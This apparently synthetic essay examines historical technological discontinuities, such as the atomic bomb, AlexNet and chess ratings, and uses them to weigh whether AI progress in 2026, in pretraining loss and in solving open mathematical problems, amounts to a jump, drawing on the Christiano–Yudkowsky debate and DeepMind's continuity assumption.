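Data-science contests come closer to the ideal because the organisers set the scoring rule before anyone enters, but few people outside a contest care about its score. Measures that matter more, such as the full cost of destroying a city or curing a disease, are usually harder to reconstruct from old records.

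### Time to react

Sempere's critic preferred to ask whether a change was abrupt for the people who had to respond. European ships, for instance, improved over centuries, but their arrival was still abrupt for the Aztecs.

This is often the more important question, but it has a similar weakness, since almost anything is abrupt for someone who isn't paying attention. To answer it fairly, one has to say who needed to respond and how long a response would take:

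time to spare = warning − time needed to respond

The Soviet government had nearly four years' warning of the atomic bomb before Hiroshima. Ord reports that a spy sent it a summary of the MAUD Committee's findings in September 1941. But the Soviet Union was fighting off a German invasion and had only about 20 scientists on its project in 1943. It tested its first bomb in 1949, eight years after the warning, so by this measure the warning came about four years too late for it to have a bomb by 1945.

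Japan had its own nuclear project, with about 100 researchers, so some of its physicists knew that a nuclear weapon was possible. But in their final demand for surrender, in the summer of 1945, the Allies did not mention a new kind of weapon. Ord argues that Japan therefore could not make an informed decision about whether to surrender.

Grace estimates that long-range missiles cut the shortest time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. The delivery time is nearly the same as the warning time, so although governments had years to prepare for the missiles themselves, their leaders would have less than half an hour after a launch to decide what to do.

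## What the cases have been taken to show about artificial intelligence

People who expect AI to improve gradually often argue that, in the history of other technologies, large jumps are rare on measures that many people work hard to improve. Because many people work hard to improve AI, they conclude that a large jump in AI is unlikely.

Grace suggested the premise that effort makes large jumps rarer, but nobody has tested it. AI Impacts and Sempere both put the rate of large jumps at very roughly 0.1 per cent a year, but neither showed that effort lowers it.

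Conclusions about AI usually concern the time when it reaches or passes human ability, and a jump at a given time is much less likely than a jump at some point in a technology's history. If the chance of a jump is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance over ten years is about 1 per cent. Sempere's figure for technologies that have a jump at some point is 1 per cent a year. Even at that rate, the chance over ten years is just under 10 per cent.

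But in a fast-moving field, even a very large jump can equal relatively few years of progress at the earlier rate. If a measure of AI doubles every year, a sudden thousandfold gain equals only about ten years of progress.

### Chess ratings and AlexNet

AI Impacts found no jumps of ten years or more in the two kinds of AI it examined. One measure was the top chess program's rating on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. That rating rose by about 50 points a year, so a ten-year jump coming a year after the last record would have needed about 550 points. A program with that lead would score about 96 per cent on average against the previous champion. Such a leap was possible, so its absence is evidence of gradual progress in chess.

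The result for image recognition is much weaker. AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 ImageNet contest and persuaded much of the field to switch to similar networks. The winning entries had got 28.2 per cent of images wrong in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011, and AlexNet got 16.4 per cent wrong:

size in years = (25.8 − 16.4) ÷ 2.4 − 1 ≈ 3

On a linear trend, a ten-year jump would have required AlexNet to cut the error rate by 26.4 percentage points, or eleven years of progress. Only 25.8 points of error were left, so even a perfect program would have fallen short. On a logarithmic scale, AlexNet was about four years ahead of the trend, and a ten-year jump would have required an error rate below 10 per cent. The trend is also very short, since it rests on only two earlier contests. AlexNet, like the first copper oxide superconductor, mattered more for changing what researchers worked on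 than for the size of its lead.

### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). It focuses on systems at least as good as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The approach relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general ability will not jump far if inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. Part of the case for this assumption is the historical base rate.

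They need to assume continuity because they plan to test their safety methods on each generation of AI and fix what fails. If AI went in one step from a chatbot to a system that made all human work obsolete, they would expect to have missed some major problem. Continuity also lets them prepare for the next few increases in scale and leave far more powerful systems for later.

Shah and colleagues assume nothing about how fast AI improves in calendar time. They think it plausible that AI will take over much of AI research, which would produce better AI and speed up research further. If ability rises by one unit each time the inputs double, then shortening the doubling time from a year to a month makes ability rise twelve times as fast, even though each doubling still adds only one unit.

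This distinction makes the historical base rate less useful to DeepMind, because AI Impacts measured jumps against the calendar. A burst of spending can cause a jump when progress is plotted against time but not when it is plotted against spending. Conversely, a neglected measure that suddenly catches up with its old trend has a discontinuity of zero years, even though it has jumped relative to the effort that went in. Yin and Wang's counts of attempts are closer to what DeepMind needs, though they ignore the size of each record.

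### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In written exchanges in 2021, Paul Christiano, who helped start AI Impacts, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated how to read this history. Christiano expected world economic output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, so people would see AI transforming the economy before the most extreme changes. Yudkowsky thought AI might have only a modest economic effect until someone built a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

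Yudkowsky has long used the first nuclear reactor to show how a small change in a cause can have a huge effect. If each neutron leads on average to *k* new ones, then:

neutrons after n generations = starting neutrons × kⁿ

If each neutron in a chain reaction produces an average of 0.99 neutrons in the next generation, a million neutrons dwindle to about 43 after a thousand generations, but if the average is 1.01, they grow to about 21 billion. Yudkowsky thinks AI could cross a similar threshold when each improvement made by AI leads to more than one further improvement.

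The reactor's builders also predicted roughly when it would cross its threshold. Below the threshold, a reactor multiplies a steady source of neutrons by 1 ÷ (1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Enrico Fermi's team tracked the rising neutron count as they stacked layers of uranium and graphite, and worked out in advance roughly which layer would start the chain reaction. People can therefore have plenty of warning of a critical threshold, but only if they know what to measure.

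People on Christiano's side accept that the atomic bomb was a huge jump, but they see it as an exception with an obvious cause. Nuclear reactions release millions of times more energy than chemical ones, and physicists knew this decades before the bomb. They say nobody can point to a similar untapped source of capability in AI. Yudkowsky suspects that general intelligence is such a source, different in kind from the abilities of narrower systems. His main example is that human brains are built much like those of chimpanzees, yet only humans went to the Moon. Christiano replies that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for anything like building rockets. He sees the human lead as a jump on a measure that evolution neglected, whereas AI companies are trying to improve the measures they care about.

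Yudkowsky and the gradualists also disagree about the Wright brothers' flight of 1903. Yudkowsky takes it to show that a small team with the right idea can do something new without a long series of increasingly profitable aeroplanes coming first. Gradualists answer that few people were working on flight and that the Flyer had little practical effect. The speed records support this answer, since the Flyer was no faster than the ocean liners of a few years later. But they do not settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky is concerned about a first version that is dangerous before it is useful.

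Much of the disagreement is about what happens between a new idea and its results. Christiano thinks a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one. In a small field nobody notices it until it takes the lead, but in a large field people notice and invest well before then, so an observer can follow the smooth progress of both technologies and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. He guessed that big jumps account for only about a tenth of progress, measured in logarithms, on problems people care about. AI Impacts put the share at 16 per cent for trends that people had picked partly because they looked abrupt.

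A commenter objected that software makes it easier to get from an idea to a result, because existing computers and operating systems handle most of the details, and that a dangerous AI would not need a good user interface. Christiano also noted that a large private project can look like a jump to outsiders if its staff announce nothing until it succeeds, even though they have watched it improve. He thought such surprises were becoming rarer.

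### Pretraining loss since early 2026

OpenAI opened some of its private data to outsiders on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a measure of its models' progress since GPT-3.5. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, a stage called *pretraining*. They can then test it on text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the score:

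loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (lower is better), and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent, respectively.

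Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

This looks more like a change of rate than a step. If a full year's progress at the new rate had arrived all at once, a year after the last record, the calculation would give:

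size in years = 0.156 ÷ 0.022 − 1 ≈ 6

That is too small to count as even a moderate discontinuity. The change in rate is still dramatic, since a fall of 0.1 in the loss used to take about four and a half years and now takes less than eight months. This is close to the eightfold increase in the rate at which the airspeed record rose after 1956.

However, fitting two lines that meet at a bend will make a single step look like a change of rate if only a few months of data follow the step. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that much of the fall was catching up. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research producing results at once. If gw is right, the fast rate should not last, and the earlier slow rate was a poor guide to what OpenAI could have achieved.

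Results for individual models give this some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model released in between, had a lower loss, and the later GPT-5.5 roughly matched it. AI Impacts' method counts only new records, so most of the fall in loss up to GPT-5.5 would not count. But Mowshowitz also reports another large improvement by GPT-6.2, and one more in an unreleased model.

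The shape of the curve could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz attributes this worry to Toby Ord but doubts it himself. The test used little text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change may have hidden some progress in 2024. It would not explain a fall in 2026 unless the method changed again.

### Other measures of ability

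Loss leaves out a large part of AI progress. After pretraining, developers use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for successful answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on this stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, a difference due mostly to reinforcement learning.

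The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one such index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, about when models trained to reason at length appeared. This too is a change of rate, but a much gentler one, since a year at the new rate puts AI only 0.9 years ahead of the old trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures and found that a single straight line, with no acceleration, fitted one of them best. That measure allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on.

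The sharp break of 2026 does not appear in the capability index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a research note in which METR suggests that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. That is only a hypothesis, but the mismatch shows that whether a break appears can depend on the measure chosen.

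Even a single company's progress can be hard to classify. The writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their rate of progress once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic's acceleration came from the same improvement in reinforcement learning as OpenAI's, only later, and the field as a whole did not speed up twice. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) instead sees a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Both descriptions fit reasonably well because there are so few models.

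None of these graphs directly tests DeepMind's assumption, because they all plot progress against time. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against the computing power used in training, which would be a much better test. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that extra research labour from AI has already about doubled the speed of progress. Labour is an input, so this part of the acceleration is consistent with continuity. But he thinks some of the acceleration came from AI progress becoming easier, which means more improvement for the same input.

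Davidson's analysis also suggests that the counterpart to the reactor's k might be the strength of a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. He now thinks it moderately more likely than before that this loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without more computing power. He considers this far from inevitable, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the loop down.

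### Thirty-two open problems in six months

Progress in mathematics looks far more abrupt than progress in loss. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, so those years can have had at most 31:

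past rate ≤ 31 ÷ 34 ≈ 0.91 a year

size in years ≥ 32 ÷ 0.91 − 0.5 ≈ 35

If the half-year counts as a single advance, this is at least a moderate discontinuity, and it would be a large one if mathematicians had resolved ten or fewer of the problems in those 34 years. Both estimates use the average rate. At the pace of the best earlier year, which had four solutions, 32 solutions would be only seven and a half years ahead.

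Treating the half-year as one advance also favours finding a discontinuity, because the solutions came from separate projects. Each solution adds about one year of progress at the old rate, too little to be a discontinuity on its own. The closest thing to a single step was OpenAI's release, on 6 October, of papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The papers fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14.

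Those 4,000 problems suggest a huge increase in attempts. The model used an average of about three hours of ordinary computing per result, so OpenAI could try far more problems in a year than mathematicians could. A jump in progress over time might therefore look much smaller when measured against the number of attempts, but nobody has a count of how often people had tried these problems before.

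Most of the AI solutions were not counterexamples, an easy kind of result in which a single case disproves a general claim. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

A count of solved problems leaves out partial progress. The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the pattern of the prime numbers, is that certain solutions of an equation all lie on one line, at a value of one half. In October OpenAI's model proved that none lies above seven-eighths, which excluded a large region for the first time. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the whole hypothesis. Only the November result adds to the count for this problem. Each problem is a threshold, as the width of the Atlantic was for aeroplanes, so steadily improving ability can produce a sudden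 run of solutions.

The list will also run out. At most 68 of the 100 problems remain, and solving 32 every six months would finish them in little more than a year. A slowdown after that would not mean that AI had stopped improving.

The count also does not measure what people gain from the solutions. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results in OpenAI's release. He expects that once mathematicians understood the ideas, they could do many new things with them, some of them practical. In AI Impacts' terms, solving a famous problem is closer to a measure of performance than of value.

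### How each side can read 2026

Christiano's side can point out that AI was improving at mathematics long before it solved famous open problems. Five years earlier, as Leech and colleagues note, AI systems struggled with simple school word problems. By mid-2025 they were winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI's results in mathematics could then have jumped for the same reason the land speed record did in the 1960s, when car builders borrowed jet engines that air forces had spent two decades improving. Years of progress on one measure had produced a sudden change on another. Pretraining loss, which is closer to a measure of the underlying progress in AI, shows no jump of even ten years.

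This defence works better for general ability than for any particular ability. A jump occurred in mathematics even though mathematicians had put enormous effort into the most-discussed problems, some of them for more than a century, which by the original argument should have made a jump unlikely. The effort that produced the jump had gone into something else. Applying the argument to a single ability therefore requires asking whether a tool from another field could suddenly be used for it.

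Yudkowsky's side can also accept that the loss curve is smooth and still argue that it gave little warning. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying of OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 sounds modest, and the numbers alone don't show that it separates GPT-4 from a model that solves famous problems. This is a strong point about foresight but weaker evidence for a critical threshold in general intelligence, because AI crossed hundreds of separate thresholds in mathematics without a matching jump on the broader measures.

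The evidence from 2026 therefore fits DeepMind's assumption better than it fits the simple argument that large jumps in AI are unlikely. But continuity relative to inputs protects people only if they have time to test each new model before the next one arrives. OpenAI's researchers would have had almost seven years to study what changed as loss fell by 0.15 at the old rate, compared with about one year at the new rate.
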